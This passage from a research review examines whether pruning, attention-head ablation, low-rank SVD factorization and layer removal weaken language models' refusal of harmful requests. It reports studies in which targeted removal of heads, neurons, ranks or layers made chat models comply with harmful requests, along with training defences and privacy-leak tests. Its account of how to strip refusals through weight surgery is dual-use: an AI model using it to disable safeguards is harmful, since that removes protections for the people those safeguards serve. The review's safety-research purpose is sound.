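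This is only weak evidence against selective loss. Random pruning probably did more general damage, and Patel and colleagues didn't match the two methods on task scores. Probe Pruning also scores channels partly on the harmful prompts, so it is less likely to miss channels that matter for those prompts than a method calibrated on web text alone. Patel and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used, so the margin of error is unknown.

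The "accuracy" that they report is not a task score. It measures how well a model's refusals sort harmful prompts from harmless ones, with the unpruned model's performance set to 1. False acceptance is how often the model fails to refuse when it should. At 30% pruning, their table gives:

| Model | Method | Accuracy | False acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Probe Pruning | 0.624 | 0.313 |
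| | AAPP | 0.741 | 0.254 |
| Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct | Probe Pruning | 0.820 | 0.169 |
| | AAPP | 0.858 | 0.092 |

The figures in the text again differ from those in the table. For Llama, the text gives Probe Pruning's accuracy as 0.575 and the two false acceptance rates as 0.353 and 0.216. AAPP is ahead in both versions, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its size.

Patel and colleagues report no perplexity, knowledge or math scores, so their study can't show whether refusal fell further than capability, or how reserving channels for harmful prompts in AAPP affected other tasks. They did measure the toxicity of the answers, which on Llama peaked at 0.044 with Probe Pruning and stayed near the unpruned level of 0.0075 with AAPP. They caution that toxicity scores can also fall at high pruning ratios because the text gets worse.

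Broader comparisons of pruning methods don't necessarily fill this gap, even when they include a safety category. *Unifying Depth and Width Pruning for LLMs via Binary Knapsack Optimization* (2026) has a "Safety, Bias & Ethics" category, but its tests are Winogender (gender bias), TruthfulQA and Moral Stories, none of which measures refusal of harmful requests. In one comparison, the width-pruning method SliceGPT reduced a model's reading-comprehension score from 81.9 to 1.1, while its Moral Stories score rose from 51.1 to 57.1. Moral Stories is therefore a poor substitute for a refusal test, since a badly damaged model can score higher on it than the intact one. The width-pruned Minitron model doesn't provide evidence about refusal either, since it may never have had safety training.

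### Evidence that a few heads matter

Studies of attention heads measure how much refusal a model can lose when researchers seek out the heads that matter most. In the best-known early example, *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) disabled a single head in Llama-2-7B-chat, chosen separately for each harmful request. This changed about 0.006% of the model's weights and raised harmful compliance from 4% to 64%. In Vicuna-7B, which comes from the same base model, compliance rose from 27% to 55%.

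Disabling such heads barely lowered Llama's scores on five yes-or-no and multiple-choice tests. That fits the selective-loss view, but the comparison has the usual weakness that none of the tests requires the model to write an answer. The prompts also lacked Llama's official chat format. With that format, the intact model complied with none of the harmful requests, while the model with disabled heads complied with more than 30%.

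Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, found that refusal in four chat models also depended on a subset of heads, but on many more heads. They tested the models on 50 harmful requests while disabling more and more of the heads they ranked as most important for refusal. With 50 of its 1,024 heads disabled, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave fluent, detailed answers to requests it had refused. With around 200 heads disabled, the models' answers became very short or incoherent.

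Qwen-7B-Chat, one of the four models, shows that a model can appear safe when it is breaking down. It replied that it was sorry but didn't know what the user meant in 4% of its answers with 100 heads disabled and in 46% with 200 disabled. Detecting refusals by matching apology phrases would count these replies as refusals.

Huang and colleagues' main results don't include a comparison with disabling the same number of randomly chosen heads, or task scores for the models with disabled heads. The results show that refusal can fail while the model still writes fluently, but not how much other ability the model has lost when refusal fails.

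The most recent evidence that refusal is concentrated in a small part of the model comes from base models, which have had no safety training but still refuse some harmful requests. The models in *SafeEvo* (2026) refused between 15% and 48% of them. Disabling selected components, which held less than 1% of each model's parameters, reduced refusal rates to at most 0.63%. The models also complied with substantially more harmful requests, so they weren't just losing the ability to respond coherently. With only these components active, the models refused every harmful request in the test, though this doesn't establish that the components can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

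### Null results

Some evidence suggests that refusal is not concentrated in a few components. In their vision-language work, Elluru and colleagues found that pruning 30 supposedly critical components reduced refusals about as much as pruning random ones. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, found that zeroing up to 20 top-ranked heads reversed at most 1 of 39 to 50 refusals.

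The vision-language experiment is a less direct test than it seems. Its components were much larger than single heads, such as a layer's whole attention block or whole MLP. The model had 81 of them, so if the random sets came from all 81, each would have included about 11 of the "critical" ones on average. Elluru and colleagues also kept the half of each component's weights that Wanda scored highest, which may have been enough to preserve its role in refusal.

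The component that passes image information to the language model ranked as the most influential for refusal, but pruning half of it left genuine refusals at 35.8%, higher than the 32.6% average for random sets of 30 components. A smaller loss was likely from pruning a single component, but refusal evidently didn't depend on it alone, despite its high rank. Pruning all 51 "non-safety" components did the most damage. Genuine refusals fell to 27.7%, and 12.6% of answers were incoherent.

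### Why the head studies disagree

Much of the disagreement probably arises because researchers mean different things by disabling a head. Zhou and colleagues tried two methods. One flattened a head's attention so that it gave equal weight to every earlier token. The head still added a vector to the residual stream, but it no longer picked out the relevant words. The other method shrank the head's output almost to zero.

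They also chose heads in two ways, either separately for each request or once for a whole set of requests. The table shows how many percentage points harmful compliance rose in Llama-2-7B-chat, averaged over tests with one to five heads disabled:

| Heads chosen | Test set | Attention flattened | Output silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| For each request | Malicious Instruct | +46 | +22 |
| | JailbreakBench | +50 | +30 |
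| Once for the whole set | Malicious Instruct | +68 | +2 |
| | JailbreakBench | +63 | 0 |

Permanently pruning a head is like silencing it, because a deleted head adds nothing to the residual stream, but pruning also removes the same heads for every request. The closest match in the table is therefore the last column of the bottom two rows, where harmful compliance hardly changed. The jump from 4% to 64% came from flattening a head chosen for each request, so it is poor evidence of what pruning a head would do.

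The contrast was weaker in Vicuna-7B. Silencing heads chosen for the whole set raised harmful compliance by 13 points on Malicious Instruct and 8 on JailbreakBench, while flattening raised it by 11 and 33 points. The effect of losing a head evidently depends on the model, even among models with the same base.

Redundancy is another likely reason. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a head's influence can persist after its removal because the model has many redundant parameters. Suppose ten heads contribute equally to a signal, and the model refuses as long as at least six of them work. Removing any four would change nothing, but removing a fifth would end refusal, so researchers who removed only three would conclude that none of them mattered. This could explain why Huang and colleagues, who also silenced heads, but dozens at a time, found large effects.

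Rankings of the important heads also differ. Huang and colleagues found these heads mainly in the middle and upper layers, and they note that Zhou and colleagues found them mainly in early layers. Even within Llama-2-7B-chat, the ten heads that Zhou and colleagues ranked highest for flattening overlapped very little with the ten they ranked highest for silencing. A null result may therefore mean only that the ranking left out the heads that matter, and a list of "safety heads" from one method shouldn't be treated as complete.

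### Targeted removal and removal by a capability score

The head studies looked for the heads whose removal would hurt refusal most, as Wei and colleagues did with individual weights. This targeted removal measures how badly refusal can fail in the worst case. Ordinary compression instead removes parts that score low on a capability measure such as Wanda's, so it has similar effects only if the parts that refusal needs also score low.

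Suppose an engineer prunes 20% of a model's 1,024 heads, and the capability scores have no relation to refusal. Each head has a 20% chance of being removed. If refusal depended on three specific heads, the chance of losing all three would be about 0.8%. If it depended on 50 heads, the model would lose about 10 of them, and the remaining heads might compensate. For pruning to do much more damage than this, the heads that matter for refusal would have to score lower than average.

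The heads that support refusal may not have low capability scores. When Zhou and colleagues replaced the chat model's attention weights with the base model's and left its other weights alone, it remained nearly as safe as before. The heads apparently learned most of their role from ordinary text, before safety training, so they are probably active on ordinary text too, which would raise their capability scores. However, disabling them lowers multiple-choice test results only slightly, which suggests that their capability scores could be low. The studies of these heads don't report how a capability score would rank them. A direct comparison would only require ranking the heads of the same model both by capability score and by effect on refusal.

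Targeted removal can also make a model refuse more. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) finds attention heads that suppress refusal in reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before they answer. It reports that disabling such heads, at a threshold of 3%, brought the rate of harmful outputs below 10%. In *Pruning Unsafe Tickets*, pruning raised refusal rates, and the pruned model became less likely to begin an unsafe answer and more likely to use stock refusal phrases. Pruning by a capability score might remove both parts that support refusal and parts that suppress it, so refusal could rise or fall overall. This is one way the conditional-loss view could be right.

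### Training models to depend less on a few neurons

If refusal depends heavily on a few neurons, safety training may be able to spread it across more of them. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026), in *Addition by Subtraction*, tested this on four chat models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. During further safety training, they temporarily switched off neurons that seemed important for refusal, a few at a time, so that each model had to learn to refuse without them. After training, they switched all the neurons back on. The training data consisted of 1,000 pairs of better and worse answers to potentially harmful prompts, plus harmless examples to preserve general ability.

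They then attacked the models by removing neurons that seemed important for refusal. A judge model scored the answers to 313 harmful requests from 0 (a refusal or no useful help) to 1 (specific and convincing help). The table gives the average score of the most harmful answer to each request across all rounds of the attack. In the last column, the attack could remove three times as many neurons.

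| Model | Original | After training | After training, larger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.79 | 0.13 | 0.29 |

Some of this improvement came from more safety training alone. On Gemma, the same training with no neurons switched off lowered the score from 0.71 to 0.52, about 40% of the full improvement. Switching off random neurons lowered it only slightly further, to 0.50, while the full method lowered it to 0.23. The difference between random and chosen neurons is good evidence that refusal in the original model depended on some neurons more than others.

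The trained models also resisted ordinary jailbreaks better. Across ten ways of rewording harmful requests, average compliance fell from 42–69% to 13–33%, depending on the model. Scores on four multiple-choice tests changed by less than 4 points, while TruthfulQA scores rose by 9 to 14 points.

Over-refusal stayed between 1% and 4% on 100 harmless XSTest prompts. It would probably be somewhat higher on less familiar prompts, because the training setup included 150 other harmless prompts from the same benchmark. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they didn't directly measure how widely refusal is spread in the trained models, and that methods for finding these neurons miss some and wrongly include others.

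Huang and colleagues reached a similar result by randomly switching off half the attention heads while training each model on its own responses to harmful instructions. After this training, harmful answers increased much more slowly as top-ranked heads were disabled, and over-refusal changed by less than 3 points. Before training, four kinds of automated jailbreak produced harmful answers 38% to 100% of the time. Afterwards, the rate was at most 2% in three of the models and up to 21% in Qwen2-7B.

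Neither study tested ordinary compression. A model that can refuse without its most important neurons or heads should also refuse more reliably after pruning removes some of them, but this isn't certain, because width pruning removes a much larger share of the model and damages other abilities too. Researchers could test this by pruning the original and retrained models in the same way and comparing their refusal gaps at equal task scores.

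*Mask2Shield* (2026) presents another training defense. After the training, the model gave harmful answers to only 18 of 313 requests when the 5% of MLP channels most associated with refusal were removed, and 213 of its answers were still valid text. When 10% were removed, none of its answers were valid, so the model lost the ability to write valid text before it lost much of its refusal.

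## Replacing weight matrices with low-rank approximations

Low-rank factorization could weaken refusal without deleting any layer, head or channel. Truncated SVD discards the components of each weight matrix with the smallest singular values. If refusal depends on those components, the model could stop refusing even though each matrix keeps most of its function. A brief search found no paper that measures harmful compliance after SVD compression of a chat model, so the available evidence is mostly indirect, and it supports only part of this argument.

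### How truncation could remove refusal

Suppose a weight matrix has three components, with singular values of 10, 6 and 3. Safety training then adds a fourth component with a singular value of 0.8, in a direction the original weights hardly use. SVD sorts components by size, so the safety component comes last. A rank-3 approximation keeps the first three components unchanged and drops the safety component.

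The loss looks negligible by the usual measures. The squared singular values add up to 100 + 36 + 9 + 0.64 = 145.64, so the approximation loses 0.44% of the matrix's squared norm. It keeps 96% of the sum of the singular values, the measure Asante and colleagues use for compression.

A component this weak might still matter if many layers add vectors in the same direction. If 32 layers each add a vector of length 0.8, the sum has length 25.6, which is more than the strongest component of any one matrix contributes for an input of the same size. Truncating all 32 matrices would remove the whole sum.

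Asante and colleagues give a more general version of the argument. They assume that a model refuses by producing a particular vector v, and write v in terms of the matrix's output directions:

v = λ₁u₁ + λ₂u₂ + … + λᵣuᵣ

If compression keeps only the first k directions, the closest vector that the matrix can still produce differs from v by a squared distance of

λ²ₖ₊₁ + … + λ²ᵣ

This distance can only grow or stay the same as k gets smaller. They conclude that low-rank factorization can limit a model's ability to refuse.

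The size of the loss depends on v's direction, so the formula doesn't establish that the loss is large. Dropping the last direction removes 1% of v's squared length if the coefficients are 0.7, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, but 97% if they are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.985. The argument also covers only one matrix at a time, and other layers may be able to produce the missing part.

### Truncation guided by activations

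The example above describes plain SVD, which uses only the weights. Plain SVD does so much damage that engineers would rarely use it alone. *Zero Sum SVD* (Abbasi, Thrash and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing 20% of the parameters of Vicuna-7B, a chat model, raised its perplexity from 6.8 to 18,644 with plain SVD, but only to 8.4 with the activation-aware method SVD-LLM. *SVD-LLM* (2024) reports an advantage over plain SVD at every compression level from 20% to 60%.

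Such methods multiply W by a matrix S before decomposing it. They choose S so that SSᵀ = XXᵀ, where X holds the layer's inputs on the calibration text. Abbasi and colleagues prove that the squared output error then equals the sum of the squared singular values that the method drops:

‖WX − W′X‖² = σ²ₖ₊₁ + σ²ₖ₊₂ + …

Here W′ is the compressed matrix, and the σ's are the singular values of WS. In the simplest case, where the inputs along different directions are uncorrelated, each of these values is proportional to the original singular value times the typical size of the input in that direction. The table applies this to the four-component example:

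| Component | Singular value of W | Typical input size | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Second | 6 | 1 | 6 |
| Third | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Safety, if the calibration text is ordinary prose | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.08 |
| Safety, if the calibration text consists of refusals | 0.8 | 5 | 4 |

The safety component ranks third when the calibration text consists of refusals, so a rank-3 truncation keeps it. It ranks last when the calibration text is ordinary prose, as it does in plain SVD.

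Activation-aware SVD can also discard a safety component that plain SVD would keep. Suppose the safety component had a singular value of 6 and an ordinary component had one of 0.8. Plain SVD would rank the safety component second. But if ordinary prose barely activated it, with a typical input size of 0.1, the product of its singular value and input size would be only 0.6, and the activation-aware method would drop it first. The calibration blind spot described for channels therefore applies to directions too.

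The problem remains even when a method measures the effect on the model's final predictions. Abbasi and colleagues estimate how much dropping each component would change the model's prediction error, but they calculate that error on Wikipedia text, so dropping a component that matters only for refusal would appear almost harmless.

Refusal could also weaken even when truncation keeps the safety components, because small errors build up from layer to layer. *SAES-SVD* (Hu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared Llama-2-7B's layer outputs before and after compression with SVD-LLM. Their cosine similarity fell steadily from 0.97 to 0.79 across the layers, even though each layer had the smallest truncation error possible for its rank. Such errors would probably affect many abilities, which fits the shared-loss view better than the selective one.

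### Does safety training use neglected directions?

The truncation argument holds only if safety training changes the weights in directions the original model hardly uses, and by little enough to fall below the cutoff. Researchers have some evidence about the direction of these changes but much less about their size.

Mou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace*, trained three chat models to refuse 4,000 jailbreak prompts. They compared ordinary training, which can change every weight, with training that adds only low-rank adapters. On Llama-3.1-8B, adapters reduced the success rate of WildJailbreak's attacks from 18.3% to 0.5%, while the MMLU score fell from 54.5 to 53.5. Ordinary training on the same prompts reduced attack success further, to 0.05%, but the MMLU score fell to 9.3.

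To explain the difference, they computed the eight strongest input directions of each original weight matrix and of the change that training made to it. They took the largest inner product between the two sets, which is 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other, and 1 if at least one pair coincides. The result was usually below 0.1 for adapters and generally above 0.4 for ordinary training.

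The low value for adapters is weaker evidence than it seems. Llama-3.1-8B's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large are almost always nearly perpendicular, with a typical inner product of about 0.016. If the safety directions were random, even the largest value across all of the model's matrices would be only about 0.06. Adapters evidently avoid the eight strongest directions, but that doesn't show they use the weakest ones, because thousands of directions lie in between, and a moderate truncation would keep many of them.

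Mou and colleagues trained adapters on safety, finance and programming examples. The changes from safety training overlapped less with the original model's main directions than the changes from finance and programming training did. If this holds generally, truncation could weaken refusal more than other skills learned late in training.

Size is the weaker part of the argument. When a change is perpendicular to everything the original matrix uses, on both the input and the output side, its singular values join those of the original matrix, and whether it survives truncation depends on how large they are. In the four-component example, if the safety component had a singular value of 4 instead of 0.8, a rank-3 truncation would keep it and drop the component with a value of 3. Mou and colleagues expected the adapters to make smaller changes than ordinary training, but in most layers the changes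 were larger. They didn't compare these sizes with the cutoff that a compression method would use.

Results from adapters may not carry over to released chat models, because ordinary training may produce safety changes that overlap with the original model's strongest directions. An inner product of 0.4 between a safety direction and one of these strongest directions means that 16% of the first direction's squared length lies along the other, and truncation would tend to preserve that part.

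Zhou, Qiu and colleagues (*LSSF*, 2026) found that a small number of directions can be enough to restore refusal. They first trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to classify news articles. This harmless training reduced refusals on AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to 9% and 4%. They then estimated how the weights of a safe model differ from those of an unsafe one, kept only a low-rank part of the difference, and added it to the weakened models. Both models then refused every AdvBench request, and their accuracy at classifying news changed by no more than one percentage point.

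An earlier method adds the full difference instead. It worked about as well on Qwen but worse on Llama. Llama refused only 51% of the AdvBench requests, and its classification accuracy fell from 86% to 69%. The newer method also amplifies the strongest components it keeps, so the two methods differ in more than rank.

This supports the idea that refusal needs few directions, but it doesn't show that those directions are weak. The method selects the strongest directions in a safe model's activations as it refuses harmful requests. An activation-aware compression method would keep the same directions if its calibration data contained enough refusals. A low-rank safety change can still have large singular values, since rank depends on the number of directions and not on their size.

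### Safety-relevant ranks in Llama 2

In 2024, Wei and colleagues removed ranks, meaning single components of a weight matrix's output, from Llama 2's chat models. They found that a small set of ranks, about 2.5% of the total, was responsible for much of the models' refusal and could be separated from the ranks that general tasks need. Removing that set greatly weakened refusal but mostly preserved accuracy.

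A compression method calibrated on general text might discard such ranks, so this is the best evidence that truncation could selectively harm refusal. But Wei and colleagues removed the ranks deliberately and didn't test whether an ordinary compression method would remove them.

Another of their results suggests that part of refusal is well protected from compression. Removing only the most safety-relevant rank, out of 4,096, lowered Llama-2-7B-chat's average accuracy on six tests from 0.58 to 0.38. Random guessing would score about 0.375, because three of the tests have two possible answers and three usually have four. This rank, like the weights with the highest safety scores, was evidently vital for ordinary language too, so any reasonable compression method would keep it.

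Wei and colleagues also removed the ranks that mattered least for refusal. This is close to a direct test of activation-aware SVD, because they kept only the directions that the model used most when it refused. As they removed more ranks, attacks that manipulate how the model picks its next word succeeded slightly less often. Results against adversarial suffixes varied, perhaps because the suffixes had been optimized for the original model.

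This is a best case, because a compression method would normally calibrate on general text rather than refusals. Average accuracy stayed above 0.5, but after correcting for guessing, a score of 0.5 is only about 61% of the original. The result still shows that low-rank approximation need not weaken refusal when the calibration data contains the right examples, as the conditional-loss view predicts.

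Wei and colleagues also found that safety and general ability overlapped less in the MLP layers than in attention, whether they compared single weights or ranks. The choice of which matrices to compress may therefore affect refusal. A method that preserves general ability will tend to preserve the safety directions in attention too, but could more easily lose them in the MLP. Abbasi and colleagues' method keeps more ranks in the MLP, and fewer in the query and key matrices, than SVD-LLM does at the same overall size. That might help refusal, but they didn't measure it.

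### Private data after factorization

Asante and colleagues ran the broadest study of how low-rank factorization affects safety-related behavior. They tested Llama-2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, in base and chat versions, and Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion. But they compressed only the base version of Llama-2-13B and Qwen2.5-7B.

Llama's weight matrices were factorized with plain SVD, FWSVD and BASEL. FWSVD gives more weight to parameters that strongly affect the model's predictions, and BASEL chooses which directions to keep by their relevance to meaning. The factorizations kept 70%, 50% or 30% of the sum of each matrix's singular values.

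One test measured whether a model repeats private information, such as a phone number, that a user had given earlier in the conversation. The researchers asked for the information either directly or after showing the model examples of an assistant declining such requests. The table gives the percentage of requests that each version of Llama-2-13B refused, and the percentage for which it leaked the information:

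| Version | Refused, no examples | Leaked, no examples | Refused, after examples | Leaked, after examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncompressed | 2.4 | 5.7 | 49.3 | 3.3 |
| SVD, 70% | 0.0 | 47.3 | 49.0 | 23.6 |
| SVD, 50% | 0.1 | 56.6 | 40.8 | 29.2 |
| FWSVD, 70% | 0.0 | 26.3 | 48.3 | 13.3 |
| FWSVD, 50% | 0.1 | 49.2 | 27.4 | 25.1 |
| BASEL, 70% | 0.0 | 42.0 | 8.9 | 21.4 |
| BASEL, 50% | 0.3 | 42.4 | 2.3 | 27.3 |

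Leaks increased in every compressed version. The uncompressed Llama-2-7B, about half the size of the 13B model, leaked nothing without examples and 0.6% with them. On this test, someone who wanted a smaller model that protects private data would have done better with the 7B model.

Asante and colleagues attribute the increase to damaged safety mechanisms, but their refusal rates don't support that explanation well. Without examples, the full model refused only 2.4% of requests, so fewer refusals can't account for a rise of more than 40 points in leaks. About 92% of its answers neither refused nor leaked anything. With examples, the 70% SVD version refused as often as the full model and still leaked seven times as much. Compression must have changed what the model did when it didn't refuse, perhaps by making it more likely to copy text from the conversation.

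BASEL is the exception, since its refusals after examples in the prompt fell from 49% to 9% at the 70% level. But the base model had no safety training, so even this drop is a loss of the ability to imitate those examples.

When the examples showed an assistant giving the information away, compression made little difference. The full model leaked 33.5% of the time and the compressed versions 29% to 34%. (The 50% rows for SVD and FWSVD are identical in this test, so one of them may be a copying error.)

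Another privacy test measured whether models reproduced email addresses from their training data. Leaks nearly disappeared after compression, probably because the models retained less of that data. After SVD at 70%, Qwen2.5-7B's leakage rate fell from 0.44% to 0.003%, and its rate of refusing to give an address fell from 5.3% to 0.1%. Leakage is therefore a poor substitute for measuring refusal, since both can fall together.

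The baseline in this test is also doubtful, because the figures for the uncompressed Llama models match those that Asante and colleagues list elsewhere for versions with extra math training. The base 13B model leaked 1.9%, not 4.0%, though every compressed version still leaked less than that.

### Moral judgments and altered text

Asante and colleagues also asked the models whether short descriptions of everyday actions were morally wrong. These are the percentages of correct answers, first without examples in the prompt and then with them:

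| Singular values kept | SVD | FWSVD | BASEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| All (uncompressed) | 52.9 / 63.1 | 52.9 / 63.1 | 52.9 / 63.1 |
| 70% | 41.9 / 64.8 | 37.8 / 77.2 | 38.5 / 60.4 |
| 50% | 12.8 / 56.7 | 13.7 / 51.0 | 13.5 / 59.4 |
| 30% | 5.0 / 53.4 | 6.3 / 41.9 | 7.5 / 17.9 |

Each question has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. Without examples, the full model barely did better than that, so it had almost no measurable moral judgment to lose. Poor judgment alone can't explain a score of 5%, because being wrong 95% of the time would require telling right answers from wrong ones. The compressed models probably failed to give usable answers, although Asante and colleagues report scoring only definite answers.

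When given examples, two of the compressed models scored higher than the full model, one by 14 points. This contradicts the paper's summary, which says that compressed models stayed below the baseline. It also suggests that the examples mainly helped the models answer in the right form.

Asante and colleagues also added jailbreak instructions, such as telling the model that it was an immoral assistant, and measured how often it then called an immoral action "not wrong." The rate was 22% for the 13B base model and 38% for its chat version, and 10% for the 7B base model and 45% for its chat version. The chat models probably did worse because they are better at following instructions, including bad ones. The researchers list no compressed models in this test, so it provides no evidence about compression.

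Their last relevant test used text that an attacker had altered slightly, for example by misspelling words or replacing them with synonyms. The models had to classify the sentiment of a sentence (SST-2), decide whether two questions meant the same thing (QQP), or judge whether one sentence followed from another (MNLI). The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, between the original and altered text:

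| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-13B, uncompressed | 18.8 | 37.5 | 6.8 |
| SVD, 70% | 17.3 | 16.4 | 2.3 |
| SVD, 50% | 19.6 | 9.9 | −3.2 |
| SVD, 30% | −3.5 | 1.6 | 13.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, uncompressed | 21.9 | 63.4 | 23.7 |
| SVD, 70% | 2.3 | 1.2 | 16.2 |
| SVD, 50% | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2.3 |

Asante and colleagues conclude that compression generally makes models more robust. They suggest that this happens because truncation removes the smallest singular values, which reduces the ratio of the largest remaining value to the smallest. In the four-component example, that ratio would fall from 12.5 to 3.3.

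A simpler explanation is that the compressed models had less accuracy to lose. Suppose a full model scores 90% on the original text and 50% on the altered text, a drop of 40 points. A broken model that guesses would score 50% on both and show no drop. Asante and colleagues don't give the compressed models' accuracy on the original text, so their figures can't rule this out. Compressed Qwen's drops of 0.02 points are what one would expect from a model that ignores its input. The pattern also isn't consistent, since six of the nine compressed Llama versions had a larger drop on MNLI than the full model.

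None of these tests includes harmful requests, and handling misspelled movie reviews is a different ability from resisting jailbreaks. The study gives good reason to check compressed models for privacy leaks, but it doesn't show whether low-rank factorization weakens refusal.

### What SVD compression papers measure

*LOWRANKARENA* (Shao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares five low-rank compression methods under the same conditions. It tests base models on perplexity and nine multiple-choice benchmarks, two of them on math, and instruction-tuned models on MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU), grade-school math and instruction following. It does not test refusal, but it warns that compression "may unpredictably impact downstream safety guardrails" and urges users to check safety again.

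Developers of individual methods make similar choices. Abbasi and colleagues report perplexity, multiple-choice accuracy, speed and memory use. Hu and colleagues' main results are perplexity and average accuracy on seven benchmarks. *Advancing SVD-based LLM Compression via Layer-Wise Error Model Search* (2026) includes sample answers from compressed versions of Qwen3-8B, but the prompt is a harmless question about an AI assistant's responsibility. Several of these researchers compressed chat models, such as Vicuna-7B, so they could have measured refusal with little extra work.

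Shao and colleagues' results for instruction-tuned models suggest that refusal would often be impaired after compression. The table gives scores for models that keep 80% of the parameters in the compressed matrices and receive no healing. Basis Sharing reuses some of the factors across layers, and MoDeGPT compresses related matrices together.

| Model | Instruction following | Math (GSM8K) | MMLU-Pro |
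|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, uncompressed | 75.6 | 76.7 | 37.4 |
| SVD-LLM | 12.8 | 2.7 | 12.2 |
| Basis Sharing | 10.7 | 4.7 | 13.7 |
| MoDeGPT | 11.6 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, uncompressed | 34.4 | 88.3 | 47.7 |
| SVD-LLM | 11.5 | 19.2 | 24.6 |
| Basis Sharing | 10.4 | 31.8 | 25.8 |
| MoDeGPT | 8.9 | 0.0 | 20.8 |

MoDeGPT's result on Llama shows how much multiple-choice tests can miss. The compressed model kept nearly 80% of the original's above-chance score on MMLU-Pro, where questions have up to ten options and guessing scores about 10%. But it solved no math problems, and its instruction-following score was no better than the 11% to 15% scored by versions with only 40% of the parameters left.

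Dhoka and colleagues found that removing layers reduced refusal and instruction following by similar amounts. If the same holds for low-rank factorization, these models have probably lost most of their ability to refuse selectively, along with many other abilities.

Shao and colleagues also found that compression can change a model's decisions without changing its average scores much. After MoDeGPT compressed the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, the model answered "yes" to only 3.6% of the questions in BoolQ, a yes-or-no test, although "yes" was correct for 62%. When they repeated the compression with different samples of Wikipedia text as calibration data, BoolQ accuracy varied by up to 27 percentage points, while average accuracy on six other tests varied by 0.3.

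Refusing is also a choice between two kinds of answer, so it might shift in the same way. If it does, a researcher who compresses a chat model only once could find a large change in refusal that comes mostly from the calibration sample. Repeating the compression with several different samples would guard against this.

The closest direct tests of refusal in compressed models use techniques other than low-rank factorization. Chhabra and Khalili studied chat models after pruning or quantization and found, for each compression method, a direction in the model's activations that controlled refusal. Removing this direction made the models comply with harmful requests much more often, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The refusal mechanism evidently survived pruning and quantization. Low-rank factorization might affect the mechanism differently, because it removes entire directions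 from what a matrix can produce.

Low-Rank Clone, which kept most of its teacher's refusals, doesn't fill the gap either, because it trains the smaller model during compression. Shao and colleagues have released their compressed checkpoints, including instruction-tuned ones, so anyone could run a refusal test on them. Many of those models are too damaged for the test to show much about refusal in particular. A more useful test would use a model that keeps well over 80% of its parameters, so that it could still solve math problems and follow instructions.

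## Whether the layers scored as redundant are the ones refusal needs

Block Influence doesn't seem to single out the layers that refusal depends on most. Researchers disagree about where refusal lies in a model, but few of the layers that Dhoka and colleagues removed are in the places those researchers name. Refusal still weakened in all four pruned models. At least one other redundancy score does remove layers that may be important for refusal, but the researchers who reported that cut didn't measure refusal afterward.

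### Removing layers until a model complies

In *Defending Large Language Models Against Jailbreak Attacks via Layer-specific Editing*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to locate refusal. They removed a run of consecutive layers, up to about half the model, and gave the shortened model a harmful request. If it complied, they counted every layer in that run as a candidate "safety layer". They repeated this with other runs and requests, and identified the layers counted most often as the model's safety layers.

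They tested Mistral-7B, Vicuna-7B and two sizes of Llama 2 on 100 plain harmful requests. Removing certain layers made all four models comply with more of the requests, and these safety layers were mostly early ones. For their later experiments, they used layers 4–6 of Llama-2-7B and layers 2–6 of Mistral-7B. Both models have 32 layers.

The method makes it easy to find a harmful answer because it tries many cuts, and a 32-layer model allows about 400 of them. If each had an independent 1% chance of producing a harmful answer to a given request, at least one would do so 98% of the time. Real cuts overlap, so the true figure would be lower, but a harmful answer found this way still shows only that some cuts can produce one. An engineer who compresses a model makes a single cut, chosen by a capability score, and might never choose one that does.

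The order of the search could also favor early layers. Zhao and colleagues describe starting at layer 1 and stopping when the model gives a harmful answer. If they stopped the whole search there, later layers were less likely to be counted. Their printed algorithm doesn't include this stop, so it's unclear how much this matters.

They report no task scores for the shortened models, and their two helpfulness tests cover only models they had edited to be safer. The sample answers suggest many of the shortened models were badly damaged. When asked about siphoning gas discreetly, Llama-2-7B with layers 7–11 removed suggested a gas station where one could fill up a tank, and this counted as a successful attack.

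The Mistral and Vicuna results are also hard to interpret because Zhao and colleagues gave both models a system prompt telling them to be safe. They added it because Mistral complied with 65% of plain harmful requests without one. Removing layers may have made these models worse at following that prompt, rather than removing refusals learned in training.

Their editing experiment avoids some of these problems. They retrained selected layers of Mistral so that its last layers would favor refusals. Editing only layer 4 cut the success rate of one automated jailbreak from 85% to 12%, compared with 19% for layer 13 and 78% for layer 26. Early and middle layers are evidently good places to add refusal, though the original model may not have relied on those layers to refuse.

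### Transplanting layers from safety-trained models

Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, instead copied selected weights from a safety-trained model into a model with the same architecture but no safety training. They did this with two pairs of models, a 28-layer pair descended from Qwen and a 32-layer pair descended from Llama-3.1-8B. For each test they kept up to 30 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other model answered.

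The table shows how many of 30 prompts the partner refused after receiving all the attention weights or all the MLP weights:

| Test | Qwen pair, attention | Qwen pair, MLP | Llama pair, attention | Llama pair, MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwinPrompt | 5 | 19 | 5 | 21 |
| SGXSTest | 2 | 17 | 0 | 4 |
| AdvBench | 10 | 27 | 0 | 17 |

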